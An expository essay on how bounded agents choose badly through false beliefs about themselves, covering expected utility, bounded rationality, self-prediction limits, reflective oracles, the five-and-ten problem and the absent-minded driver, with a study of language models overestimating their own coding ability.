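# Apparent Irrationality from Imperfect Self-Knowledge in Bounded Decision Makers

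## What does it mean to choose badly through not knowing oneself?

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. An agent can choose badly because it is mistaken about itself, though people usually blame its goals, its information about the world or its reasoning. For example, someone who carries three files home on Friday and opens none of them may have wanted to finish the work and known how long it would take, but misjudged how she would spend the weekend. Carrying the files looks pointless to an onlooker, but it made sense given what she expected of herself.

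Explanations of this kind are attractive and easy to overuse. To say when they work, we need to explain what a good choice is and what changes when the chooser has limited time, memory and computing power.

### Utility, belief and policy

The standard account of good choice has few parts. A *utility function* is a numerical statement of how much an agent wants each outcome. A *belief*, in the technical sense, is a set of probabilities for what may happen. Multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the products, and the result is the *expected utility* of an option:

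EU(a) = Σ p(x | a) · u(x)

Here a is the option, x runs over the possible outcomes, p(x | a) is the probability of x if the agent takes a, and u(x) is the utility of x. By this standard, a rational agent takes the option with the highest total. The formula rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives its three conditions: the agent can rank any two options, and its rankings never form a circle; no option is infinitely better than another; and mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change how the agent ranks them. An agent whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as though it were maximising expected utility. The theorem takes the probabilities as given, so an agent can meet all three conditions and still use wrong probabilities, including probabilities about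 its own behaviour.

In an invented example, a man walking home can take a short cut that passes a bar or a longer way that avoids it. The long way is worth 0 to him. The short cut is worth 2 if he walks past the bar and −10 if he goes in. He thinks he will walk past with probability 0.95, so the short cut looks worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4, and he takes it. The true probability is 0.6, which makes the short cut worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8. The short cut is better than the long way only if the true probability is above 10/12, about 0.83.

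The walker's 0.95 is a belief about his own *policy* (a strategy, in game theory), the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it may meet. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) define a policy as a map from each history, the sequence of everything the agent has done and perceived so far, to the next action. A belief maps each history and action to probabilities for what the agent will perceive next. The worth of an action a, which can be written Q(a, π), is the utility the agent can expect if it does a now and follows policy π from then on, with later rewards counting for less.

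An agent that plans ahead has to put some policy into the formula, but it may not be the policy the agent will follow. Let π be the real policy and π̂ the policy that the agent expects of itself. The agent picks the action with the highest Q(a, π̂) and gets, on average, Q(a, π). For the walker's short cut, Q(a, π̂) is 1.4 and Q(a, π) is −2.8. The expected policy π̂ is one part of the agent's *self-model*, which is what the agent believes about its own policy, beliefs, wants and machinery (the processes, in a brain or a program, that turn information into a choice).

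### Good choice with limited means

Real agents cannot do all the calculations the formula requires. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Herbert Simon (1953) set out to describe rational choice by organisms with limited computational ability. He began by saying that part of what theorists treat as the environment may lie inside the organism. An animal's capacity for calculation limits how it can choose, just as its top speed limits what it can do.

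Simon's main example is a man selling a house. The seller settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it, without ranking every conceivable price. The acceptable price rises when good offers come easily and falls when they do not. Simon thought that chess players look for a good move in much the same way, without searching for the best one. He worked through two combinations of about eight moves, and a complete analysis of each needed only about 100 lines of play. Simon (1955) published the idea under the same title in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, and the name *bounded rationality* followed in 1957.

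Bounded rationality is the study of good choice by agents with limited time, memory, information and computing power. It is different from cataloguing human error, though readers often confuse the two. The wiki entry *Bounded Rationality* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, classes it as a type of rationality and says it aims to explain why some behaviour is the best a limited agent can do.

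The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in which fully checking 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency requires about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases and would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. From the same limit, one can conclude that full consistency is the wrong standard for people, as Simon would, or keep the standard and record that people fail it, which is how the encyclopedia classes the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on biases. Computer scientists have a standard that takes limits into account, called *bounded optimality*, which a program meets if it is the best one that a given machine can run in a given environment.

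A sensible decision procedure can lead to a choice that looks foolish. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes a traveller who will book the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of her conference, has three stars and includes breakfast. She rejects an excellent room at $100 because it is six miles away, then books a barely adequate one near the top of her price range. If she were shown both rooms, she would probably choose the $100 one.

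The traveller in the story may know exactly how she searches and accept a poor room now and then to keep the search short. Her ability to search is limited, but she has imperfect self-knowledge only if she is mistaken about that limit.

### Four sources of a bad choice

Suppose the walker takes the shortcut and an onlooker calls it a bad choice. The problem could lie in any of four places. The walker and the table are both invented, and the figures in the table's last column use his own utilities and the true probabilities.

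| Source | The walker's case | Short cut looks worth | Short cut is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd goals | An evening in the bar is worth 3 to him, where most people would put it at −10. He knows that he goes in four times out of ten. | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| False belief about the world | He knows that he goes in four times out of ten when the bar is open, but he is 90% sure that it is shut tonight. It is open. | 1.52 | −2.8 |
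| Faulty optimisation | He has every figure right and botches the sum, or takes his usual road without comparing. | Whatever the botched sum gives, if he does one | −2.8 |
| False self-model | He knows that the bar is open and does the sum correctly, but he thinks he will walk on with probability 0.95. | 1.4 | −2.8 |

The man with odd goals chooses badly only by someone else's utility function. The other three would each regret the route if they saw the true figures. To choose better, one needs the bar's opening hours, another needs help with arithmetic, and the man with the false self-model needs a record of his past evenings.

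Tětek and colleagues also sort limited agents into four kinds, though along different lines: those that optimise imperfectly, have a wrong utility function, have a wrong model of the environment, or discount the future too steeply. (Steep discounting belongs with goals in the table above.) They let each agent rewrite its own policy as it runs, and find that the future value it could lose in the worst case depends on which kind it is. Take an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, so that a reward one step later counts for nine tenths as much. For the agent with the wrong utility function, their formula gives a possible loss of 0.2, which stays constant over time. For the imperfect optimiser, the possible loss starts at 0.01 and grows exponentially, passing 1.7 by the fiftieth step. These are worst-case bounds, so they do not predict how a typical agent would fare.

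That list does not include a false self-model. Tětek and colleagues do not assume that their agents know how error-prone they are, and they leave agents that do know to future work. They also doubt that this knowledge would help much, because an agent would reason about its own errors with the same faulty process it uses for all its reasoning. That worry is fair for an agent that can only introspect, but weaker when someone else keeps a record of the agent's errors.

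There are two reasons to separate the self-model from beliefs about the world, even though the walker is part of the world and the arithmetic treats his 0.95 like any other probability. First, many formal models have no place for a belief about oneself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the word "dualistic" for agents like AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that does reasonably well, under some assumptions, in every environment a computer could simulate. AIXI is not computable, so it cannot be part of any environment it reasons about, and models of this type tend to leave out reasoning about oneself. Second, the walker can influence what he is predicting. He may hope to make the 0.95 true by resolving to walk on, whereas he cannot close the bar by deciding that it is closed.

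Beliefs of this kind also matter to ordinary prudence. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes the "responsibilities of self-management" of people who know they are prone to procrastination, anger or errors of judgement. They often have to predict when they will make choices they regret, and plan around those choices.

### What an agent can be wrong about

The walker is wrong about his *later actions*. Economists have studied this kind of self-ignorance the most, and it is the easiest to check, since anyone can compare his forecast with what he did.

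An agent can also be wrong about its *present beliefs and wants*. A clerk might apply for promotion because he thinks he wants more responsibility, when he actually wants to get away from his manager, who will still be his manager after the promotion. His wants are ordinary, but he bases his plans on a mistaken belief about what they are.

Third, an agent can be wrong about her *way of deciding*. Thorstad's traveller would make this mistake if she believed she had compared all the rooms in town. She would then recommend her hotel to colleagues as the best available and see no reason to search longer next time.

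The last is the *reliability of the agent's machinery*, which language models have been shown to misjudge. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts, each for a short programming task. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it failed; declining cost nothing. The researchers picked the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting everything therefore earned nothing on average, while perfect self-knowledge would have earned 50 cents per contract. Every model overestimated its chances. Its decisions roughly maximised expected utility given those estimates, but they were poor because the estimates were too high. The walker likewise calculated correctly from an inaccurate probability of 0.95.

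The experiment has limits. The newest models it tested were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. All the models had to answer without hidden reasoning, because with it they could have solved the task before estimating their chances. The estimates are also self-reports, although they predicted the models' decisions well.

Two of the models show the benefit of allowing for one's own unreliability. GPT 4.1 accepted nearly as many contracts after repeated failures as before, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. It took fewer chances, though it had become no better at telling the tasks it could do from those it could not. Better self-knowledge explains only part of this change, because its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptances did. Barkan and colleagues interpret that gap as a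 sign of strong risk aversion. Still, an agent that wrongly trusts its unreliable abilities behaves differently from one that knows they are unreliable and allows for it, even when both are equally unreliable.

### The lapse needs its own explanation

A false self-model does damage only when it changes the choice. If the walker put his chance of walking on at 0.80, he would be wrong by twenty percentage points, but 0.80 is below the break-even figure, so he would go the long way and lose nothing. Underestimating that chance can also do damage. A man who would walk on 95 times in 100 but believes the figure is 60 takes the long way every night, which gives up 1.4 each time and makes him look timid or oddly averse to bars.

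When the error does change the choice, it explains only part of what happens. The walker's estimate of 0.95 explains why he takes the short cut, but not why he goes into the bar. Going in is a *lapse*, an action that departs from what the agent planned and would still endorse, and he is liable to it four times in ten whatever he believes about himself. The cause might be craving, habit, a friend at the window or a moment's inattention, and his not knowing that he would go in does not tell us which.

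The numbers divide the same way. A walker who never lapsed would take the short cut and get 2. The actual walker gets −2.8 on average, a shortfall of 4.8. If he were told the true probability, he would go the long way and get 0, recovering 2.8. He loses the remaining 2 because he is liable to lapse, and with only these two routes to choose from, he cannot recover it by knowing himself better.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) formally models the same division with two simulated agents, Alice and Beth. Both would rather eat at a vegetarian café than at a doughnut shop, but both discount the future in a way that makes them prefer doughnuts when they are close to the shop. Alice is *naive*, meaning she wrongly expects to keep to her plan. She takes the shortest road to the café, which passes a doughnut shop, and stops there. Beth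 is *sophisticated*, meaning she correctly predicts her later choices, so she takes a longer road that avoids the shop.

Alice and Beth discount delayed rewards in the same way, which is why the doughnuts tempt them both. They take different routes only because their self-models differ. If the longer road is closed, Beth can reach the café only by passing the doughnut shop. If she values the café highly enough, she correctly predicts that she will resist. Otherwise she foresees that she would never get to the café, so she goes straight to another doughnut shop, slightly nearer to where she started, and eats there.

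## Can a decision maker know its own choices in advance?

The walker could have made a better forecast with a record of his past evenings, but he would still have known only the odds for tonight. A proof from computer science shows that no agent can always find out what it will choose before it chooses, however much effort it spends, although the proof rules out less than it first seems to.

### The program that does the opposite

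Suppose a programmer has written a predictor, P. Anyone can give P the text of a program that answers either 1 or 0, and P reports which answer the program will give. A rival then writes a program, C, that does three things:

1. It gets a copy of its own text.
2. It runs P on that text.
3. It gives the answer that P did not predict.

The first step is possible because the logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can have access to its own text. C then answers 0 if P predicts 1, and 1 if P predicts 0. If P runs forever without reporting a prediction, C never answers either, and P has failed to predict that. Improving P does not help, because the rival can build a new C around the improved version.

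The table below shows why mathematicians call this a *diagonal argument*. Alan Turing used one in 1937 to prove that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to work out whether any given program will ever stop.

The argument works only if C can run P. A predictor running on a machine that C cannot access could simulate C in full and be right every time. But an agent computes its predictions about itself, so it can consult them and then act against them.

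### Predicting a choice can take longer than making it

Few agents are contrary by design, as C is. In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Lloyd (2013) asked what the halting problem implies for decision makers in general, which he calls deciders. He assumes that deciders obey the laws of physics and that a computer could in principle simulate those laws. He assigns a number d to every decider and a number k to every yes-or-no question, and defines f(d, k) as the answer that decider d gives to question k, or "fail" if she never reaches one. Lloyd extends Turing's proof to show that no program can compute f in every case. Some decisions are predictable, but there is no general way to tell in advance which ones. Even a predictor that is allowed to make mistakes must sometimes fail, although better methods can fail less and less often.

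Real deciders do not have forever, however. In Lloyd's example, a dog that has not decided to flee by a certain moment has to fight. Once silence counts as "no" after a time limit T, anyone can predict a decision by simulating the decider until the time runs out. The difficulty is then how long the prediction takes. In this invented table, three deciders answer three questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
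|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| g | no | yes | no |

The bottom row, g, reverses the answers on the diagonal, so it differs from every row above it in at least one place. A full table would have a row for every decider that answers within the time limit. If some general method could find the entry in any cell within the same limit, g could use it to look up the diagonal entry, reverse it, and still finish in time. Then g would be one of the deciders, with a row and number of its own. But on the question with that number, g would have to give the opposite of its own answer. This is impossible, so no general method can find every entry within the limit.

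Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer to predict a decision than the decider takes to make it. Lloyd adds that computing g takes at most T² steps, up to a constant factor. For a decision that takes a thousand steps, that is about a million.

He concludes from this that a decider cannot know her decision beforehand without simulating the whole process that leads to it, which is at least as much work as deciding. He thinks this explains why people feel free even if physics fixes everything they do. His conclusion goes further than the proof, which shows only that every general method is slow for some decisions. It doesn't establish whether an ordinary decision, such as what to have for dinner, is one of them.

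Lloyd supplies a counterexample himself. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order because she had seen him order before, so she did not need to simulate his brain. Lloyd could have used the same evidence to predict his own order.

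Exact prediction may still have no shortcut in most cases. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, imagine a cook who chooses among thousands of breakfasts, sometimes because he is thinking of his late wife. Overnight, scientists scan his flat and his brain and simulate his choice. Krumm and Müller argue that whether the simulation finishes before or after breakfast makes no difference to his freedom, so Lloyd's argument about time explains only why people seem free. They care more about whether a successful simulation would have to contain some counterpart of the cook's thoughts about his wife, and they conjecture that it usually would, because a computer that can reproduce the output of every program must simulate most of them step by step. They were not able to prove this. If they are right, an agent that wanted to be certain of its choice would usually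 have to go through the choice in some form, however much time it had.

Neither proof prevents the walker from knowing how often he goes into the bar, so none of this excuses him. The proofs rule out a method of self-prediction that is always right or, for agents with a time limit, one that is both always right and always quick.

### How a coin toss restores consistency

A program that cannot always predict its own answer might still know the probability of each answer. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows how to make such knowledge consistent. In computer science, an *oracle* is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program could answer in general. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle, and it stays consistent by sometimes answering at random. An oracle for the halting problem would not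 be enough, because it could predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that consult an oracle themselves.

Each question consists of a program M, which always ends by returning 1 or 0, and a probability p. Roughly, the question is whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle's answer, O(M, p), follows three rules:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is 1.
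- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the answer is 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

The contrarian program now becomes M = 1 − O(M, 0.5). It queries the oracle on whether M is more likely than not to return 1, then returns the opposite of the oracle's output. If the oracle outputs 1 with probability q, M returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

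If q is less than 0.5, M returns 1 with probability greater than 0.5, so the first rule requires the oracle to always answer 1. But then q would be 1, which is a contradiction. If q is greater than 0.5, M returns 1 with probability less than 0.5, so the oracle must always answer 0 and q would be 0, which is also a contradiction. Therefore q must be 0.5. M then returns 1 exactly half the time, and the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random.

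M can therefore learn its probability of returning 1 to any precision. If it asks the oracle whether that probability is above 0.49, the answer is 1 (yes), and if it asks about 0.51, the answer is 0 (no). But M cannot find out what it will return this time, because it reverses an answer that the oracle randomises afresh at each call, and an earlier call does not reveal that answer.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can satisfy these rules for all such questions at once. They also apply it to Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and the first player wins if the choices match. Two deterministic programs cannot both predict each other, because whichever is about to lose would switch. With a reflective oracle, each plays heads half the time. This is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by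 changing only their own strategy.

No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle. However, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that for some reflective oracles, a program can get closer and closer to the right answers, though it can never tell how close it is. The paper also uses reflective oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

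### Can you put odds on what you are about to do?

The contrarian program can sensibly assign a probability of one half to its own choice. Some philosophers deny that a person can assign any probability to her own choices while she is still making up her mind. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction".

On the modest version of the view, a diner who is still choosing between fish and pasta cannot be certain which she will order. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend a much stronger version, that she should not assign any probability to ordering fish, not even 70%. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) sets out their arguments and rejects them.

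Spohn's simplest argument is that the diner has no use for a probability for her own choice. She orders the dish she likes best, however likely or unlikely she was to order it. He also argues from the odds at which a person would bet on an event, which theorists often use to measure her probability for it. Suppose fish is worth 4 more to the diner than pasta, and someone offers her a bet that she will order pasta. If the bet costs 10 and pays 15, she gains 5 by taking it and ordering pasta, which is more than she loses by giving up the fish. If it costs 4 and pays 6, she would gain only 2, so she declines and has the fish. The odds are the same in both bets, so her willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain and doesn't measure a probability.

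Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers a diner who prefers fish to pasta and is offered a bet that pays 10 if she orders fish. She could pay any price up to 10 without losing money, because she can order the fish and collect. If betting odds measure probability, her probability of ordering fish is therefore 1. But Levi holds that an act is not a real option for someone who is certain that she will not do it. Pasta is then no longer an option, and the advice to prefer fish rules nothing out. The same would happen in every choice, so a theory of rational choice would never tell anyone to avoid something that she could do. To escape this result, Levi gives up probabilities for the acts under consideration. He says that they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, though not that having them is incoherent.

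Rabinowicz replies that Levi has tested the wrong thing, because the diner's willingness to accept a package of ordering fish and taking the bet does not show that she would take the bet on its own if she had any doubt about ordering fish. Similarly, a driver stuck behind a slow car may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but she will not accelerate if she doubts that she will change lanes. Levi answers that the whole package is under the diner's control, and that if she doubts she will order the fish after choosing to, she is no longer deliberating about it.

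The dispute is about how closely probability is tied to betting. Rabinowicz grants that a bet cannot measure the probability of an act the agent is still considering, because the offer gives the agent a new reason to act. He concludes that bets are a poor measure in such cases, and that the probability may still exist. This seems right. A small cup of water has a temperature before anyone measures it, even if a hot thermometer would warm the water and give a false reading.

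He also finds uses for these probabilities. An agent can save effort by giving little thought to an unattractive option she is unlikely to choose. The probabilities also help explain why some people cannot settle on a choice. In a well-known puzzle, a man believes that Death has predicted which of two cities he will go to and is waiting for him there. As he leans towards Damascus, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he leans towards Aleppo. He then becomes more confident that Death is in Aleppo and leans back towards Damascus.

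Denying these probabilities also causes problems for the rest of probability theory. The usual formula for the probability of an outcome B given an act A is P(A and B) / P(A), which has no value if P(A) has none. Alan Hájek argues in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that if Levi and Spohn were right, such gaps would appear every time someone deliberated rationally. Rabinowicz thinks decision theory could still work by using the conditional probabilities directly, without assigning a value to P(A). Levi accepts more drastic consequences and rejects several standard versions of decision theory.

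The philosopher James Joyce also thinks that agents can have beliefs about the acts they are considering. *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (Joyce, 2007) argues that these beliefs are unusual because they are so closely tied to the causes of the act that the agent can create the evidence for them. The diner can make "I will order fish" true by deciding on fish. The walker is less able to do this as he sets out, because he has to predict a choice that he will make later, at the door of the bar. Levi's thesis does not cover the walker's case, because Levi allows an agent to predict her own later choices as she would another person's.

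*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes a more modest claim than Levi's, that a free agent's choices cannot always be predicted, even with full information about her and even if she never decides at random. She may still predict many of her choices correctly. The contrarian program C fits this description if we count it as free, since it uses no randomness and acts contrary to any forecast it can consult.

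### Five dollars or ten

An agent that does know what it is about to do can run into a different problem. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants only money can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It should take the $10, but *Embedded Agency* explains how an agent that reasons correctly about its own source code can take the $5.

If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, its probability of taking the $10 is 0. The formula for conditional probability then requires dividing by 0, so the agent can't use it to work out what would happen if it took the $10.

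An agent that uses logical proofs can avoid dividing by zero and still do worse. *Embedded Agency* describes one that knows its own program and the program of its very simple world, which pays out whatever note the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one amount and taking the $10 leads to a smaller one. If it finds such a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find nothing, since the $10 note really is worth more. Now consider this sentence, S:

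*If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0.*

The argument that S has a proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose that S has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
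4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this much by studying its own program.
5. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb states that if one can prove "if S has a proof, S is true", one can prove S. So S does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. The agent's logic is valid, S is true, and the agent correctly proves what it will do. Its mistake is to use S to predict what it would get by taking the $10, when the second half of S is true only because the agent does not take it. More experience will not correct this mistake, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it would get.

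Changing how the agent searches for proofs helps only in easy cases. Suppose the agent accepts any proof about what the two notes lead to, looks at short proofs first and takes the better note. In the simple world it takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. In a world that behaves the same way but has a more complicated program, the spurious proof can be shorter.

Making the agent slightly unsure of itself often fails too. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same reasoning within that 95%. Uncertainty can also make the agent misjudge the option it avoids. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects the right path to go badly because it would be damaged, so it keeps going left. Making the agent try every action now and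 then is more promising. If it meets similar choices often enough, it can learn what taking the $10 note actually leads to.

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the problem by giving their agent a separate program that returns the payoff for any action fed into it. In one of their examples, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, and the agent can compare these payoffs without first determining which action it will take. The agent in the five-and-ten problem has no such program and has to work out from its own source code what each note would bring. One open problem listed in *Embedded Agency* is how an agent should do this in general when it can already prove which action it will take.

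## Why can a good plan look wrong to the agent carrying it out?

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent goes wrong about a single choice. A different difficulty arises when an agent faces the same choice more than once and cannot tell the occasions apart. Even if it starts with the best available plan, its goals stay the same, and it learns nothing unexpected, it can still conclude halfway through that it should do something else. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) described such a case in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, and theorists still disagree about how to explain it.

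### Two exits that look the same

A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home. He lives off the second exit of the highway, and getting home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he drives past both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one, he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

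An agent has *imperfect recall* if it loses information that it once had. Piccione and Rubinstein call the special case where an agent cannot tell apart two points on the same path *absentmindedness*. This can happen even to an agent with a good memory, since a driver may picture every intersection perfectly and still fail to work out that this one is the seventeenth.

Suppose first that the man has to choose one action for every exit. If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always drives on, he gets 1, so he plans to drive on. Then he reaches an exit. Given his plan, he is equally likely to be at either one, so leaving is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he gets by driving on. But if he is the sort of man who leaves at exits, he would have left at the first one. This must then be the first exit, so he should drive on, which returns him to the plan that made leaving look better.

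He can do better by choosing at random. Let him toss a weighted coin at each exit and drive on with probability p. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to drive on with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomizing at each decision can beat every fixed plan only if the agent is absentminded.

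Over 900 nights, the best plan takes him to the disastrous area 300 times, home 200 times and to the motel 400 times. No other plan does better on average given his limited memory, but an onlooker might think he is reckless or doesn't want to go home.

### The calculation at the exit

Over those 900 nights, the driver meets the first exit 900 times and the second 600 times. So when he sees an exit, it seems reasonable for him to believe with probability 900/1500, or 3/5, that it is the first.

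Now he reconsiders p, supposing that the new value will apply here and at any exit still to come. If this is the first exit, p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If it is the second, he gets 4 for leaving and 1 for driving on, which comes to 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Altogether, p is worth

R(p) = 3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 8/5 + (6/5)p − (9/5)p²

The slope is zero at p = 1/3, where R is 9/5, compared with 8/5 at the planned value of 2/3. The driver now wants to drive on one time in three, although his preferences have not changed and he always knew he would reach an exit. Unlike people who mispredict their later choices, he could have worked this out in the bar.

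Changing his mind would leave him worse off. If he repeats this reasoning at every exit, he drives on with probability 1/3 from the start, and V(1/3) is 1, no better than going to the motel every night. He is mistaken about his own behavior. He gets the figure of 3/5 by assuming that he drove on with probability 2/3 at any earlier exit, but the reasoning that makes him switch to 1/3 here would have made him switch there too.

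He can try to remove the contradiction. If he drives on with probability 1/3, the chance that he is at the first exit is 3/4, and the best p is then 1/2. That changes the chance that he is at the first exit, and the best p becomes 5/12. The sequence settles at 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the only *time-consistent* strategy, because a driver who expects to follow it will not prefer a different one when he reaches an exit. Yet V(4/9) is about 1.19, so this driver, though right about his own policy, does worse than one who keeps to the plan made in the bar, which yields 4/3.

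### Holding the other exit fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no inconsistency. At an exit, the driver can decide only what to do there, though he knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other exit. He should therefore take his behaviour at the other exit as given and ask what is best at this one.

Suppose he expects to drive on with probability 2/3 at the other exit. His two options are then worth:

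- Leave here: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- Drive on here: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 6/5 + 2/5 = 8/5

The bracket in the second line is his expected payoff if this is the first exit and he drives on, then tosses his coin at the second. Driving on and leaving are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the coin. This is true only when his probability of driving on is two in three. If he expected to drive on less often than that at the other exit, he should skip the coin and drive on here; if more often, he should skip it and leave.

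Piccione and Rubinstein had included the same arithmetic in their paper, after discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson, and they proved that the best plan passes this test in every problem of this kind. The driver who wants to switch and the driver who keeps to the plan agree on the payoffs and on the 3/5, but they disagree about whether changing the policy at this exit would also change what happens at the other.

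The reply has two weak points. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, notes that the driver ends up indifferent between all his options. He then has no positive reason to toss a coin weighted at 2/3, so it is unclear why he should be sure of tossing one at the other exit. The reply also works only if the driver has a coin. Without one, he should leave here if he expects to drive on at the other exit, and drive on here if he expects to leave there, so no plan passes the test. Aumann and colleagues find the version without a coin uninteresting, whereas Piccione and Rubinstein think it shows the puzzle in its strongest form.

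Holding the rest of one's behaviour fixed can also preserve a poor plan. In an invented example, a woman hides her spare key each morning, forgets by evening where she put it, and has time to look in only one place. Finding it under the flowerpot by the door is worth 2, finding it in the shed is worth 1, and not finding it is worth 0. If she usually hides it in the shed and looks for it there, she won't find it if she changes only one of these habits. Each habit therefore looks right given the other, even though she would do better to switch both to the flowerpot. Piccione and Rubinstein make the same point with an abstract example.

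### Which assumption should the driver make?

The table sets out four assumptions the driver might make at an exit, with the result of acting on each of them every night.

| Assumption at an exit | Drives on with probability | Average per night |
|---|---|---|
| The other exit stays at 2/3 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| A new p applies from here on, but any earlier exit was at 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| A new p applies from here on, and the old policy must survive this comparison | 4/9 | 1.19 |
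| One p applies at both exits, and the chance of being at the first exit changes with it | 0.53 | 1.28 |

The last row comes from *evidential decision theory*, in which an agent counts its choice as evidence about what it does elsewhere. In *causal decision theory*, the agent considers only what its choice would cause, which favours holding the choice at the other exit fixed. If a driver who picks p at one exit must also pick it at the other, the chance that the current exit is the first is 1/(1 + p). Schwarz shows that the expected payoff is then (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest when p is about 0.53.

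A commenter on Wei Dai's forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* pointed out that maximising that quantity is a mistake because it counts some nights twice. Under the planned policy, the driver earns a total of 1,200 over the 900 nights, or 4/3 per night, all of it on the 600 nights when he meets two exits. If he averages over the 1,500 exits instead, the payoff from each of those nights is counted twice, and the average is 2,400/1,500, or 8/5. The average is higher because he is counting per exit, although he is paid once per night, and not because reaching an exit has made him better off.

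Counting per exit is correct for some purposes, as Aumann and colleagues show in a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997). A passenger, who also cannot tell the exits apart, rides in a car that leaves the highway at each of two exits with probability 1/2. His probability of reaching the end of the highway is 1/4 before the trip but 1/3 at an exit. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if he gets there is therefore a bad buy before the trip but a good one at an exit. If he buys at every exit, he holds two tickets whenever the car reaches the end, but only one if it leaves at the first exit. His odds change without any new information, but acting on the new odds does him no harm, since he gains $5 per trip on average.

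Schwarz's draft instead changes the probabilities. If the driver counts each night once, and splits each night on which he reaches both exits equally between them, his probability of being at the first exit is 2/3 rather than 3/5. The value of choosing one p for both exits is then 4p − 3p², the same as it was in the bar. Philosophers disagree over these two ways of counting in the related Sleeping Beauty problem, where those who count as Schwarz does are called "halfers".

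Piccione and Rubinstein had considered this way of counting and found that it can lead to bets that lose money on average. Suppose a fair coin sends a driver down a road with one exit or a road with two, all three exits look alike, and he always drives on. By the halfer's count, he is on the one-exit road with probability 1/2, so he accepts a bet that pays $1.10 if he is and costs $1 if he is not. If someone offers the bet at every exit, he wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half, an average loss of 45 cents. Schwarz returned to the problem in *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015) and found that combining the two ways of counting with the two decision theories gives four different solutions.

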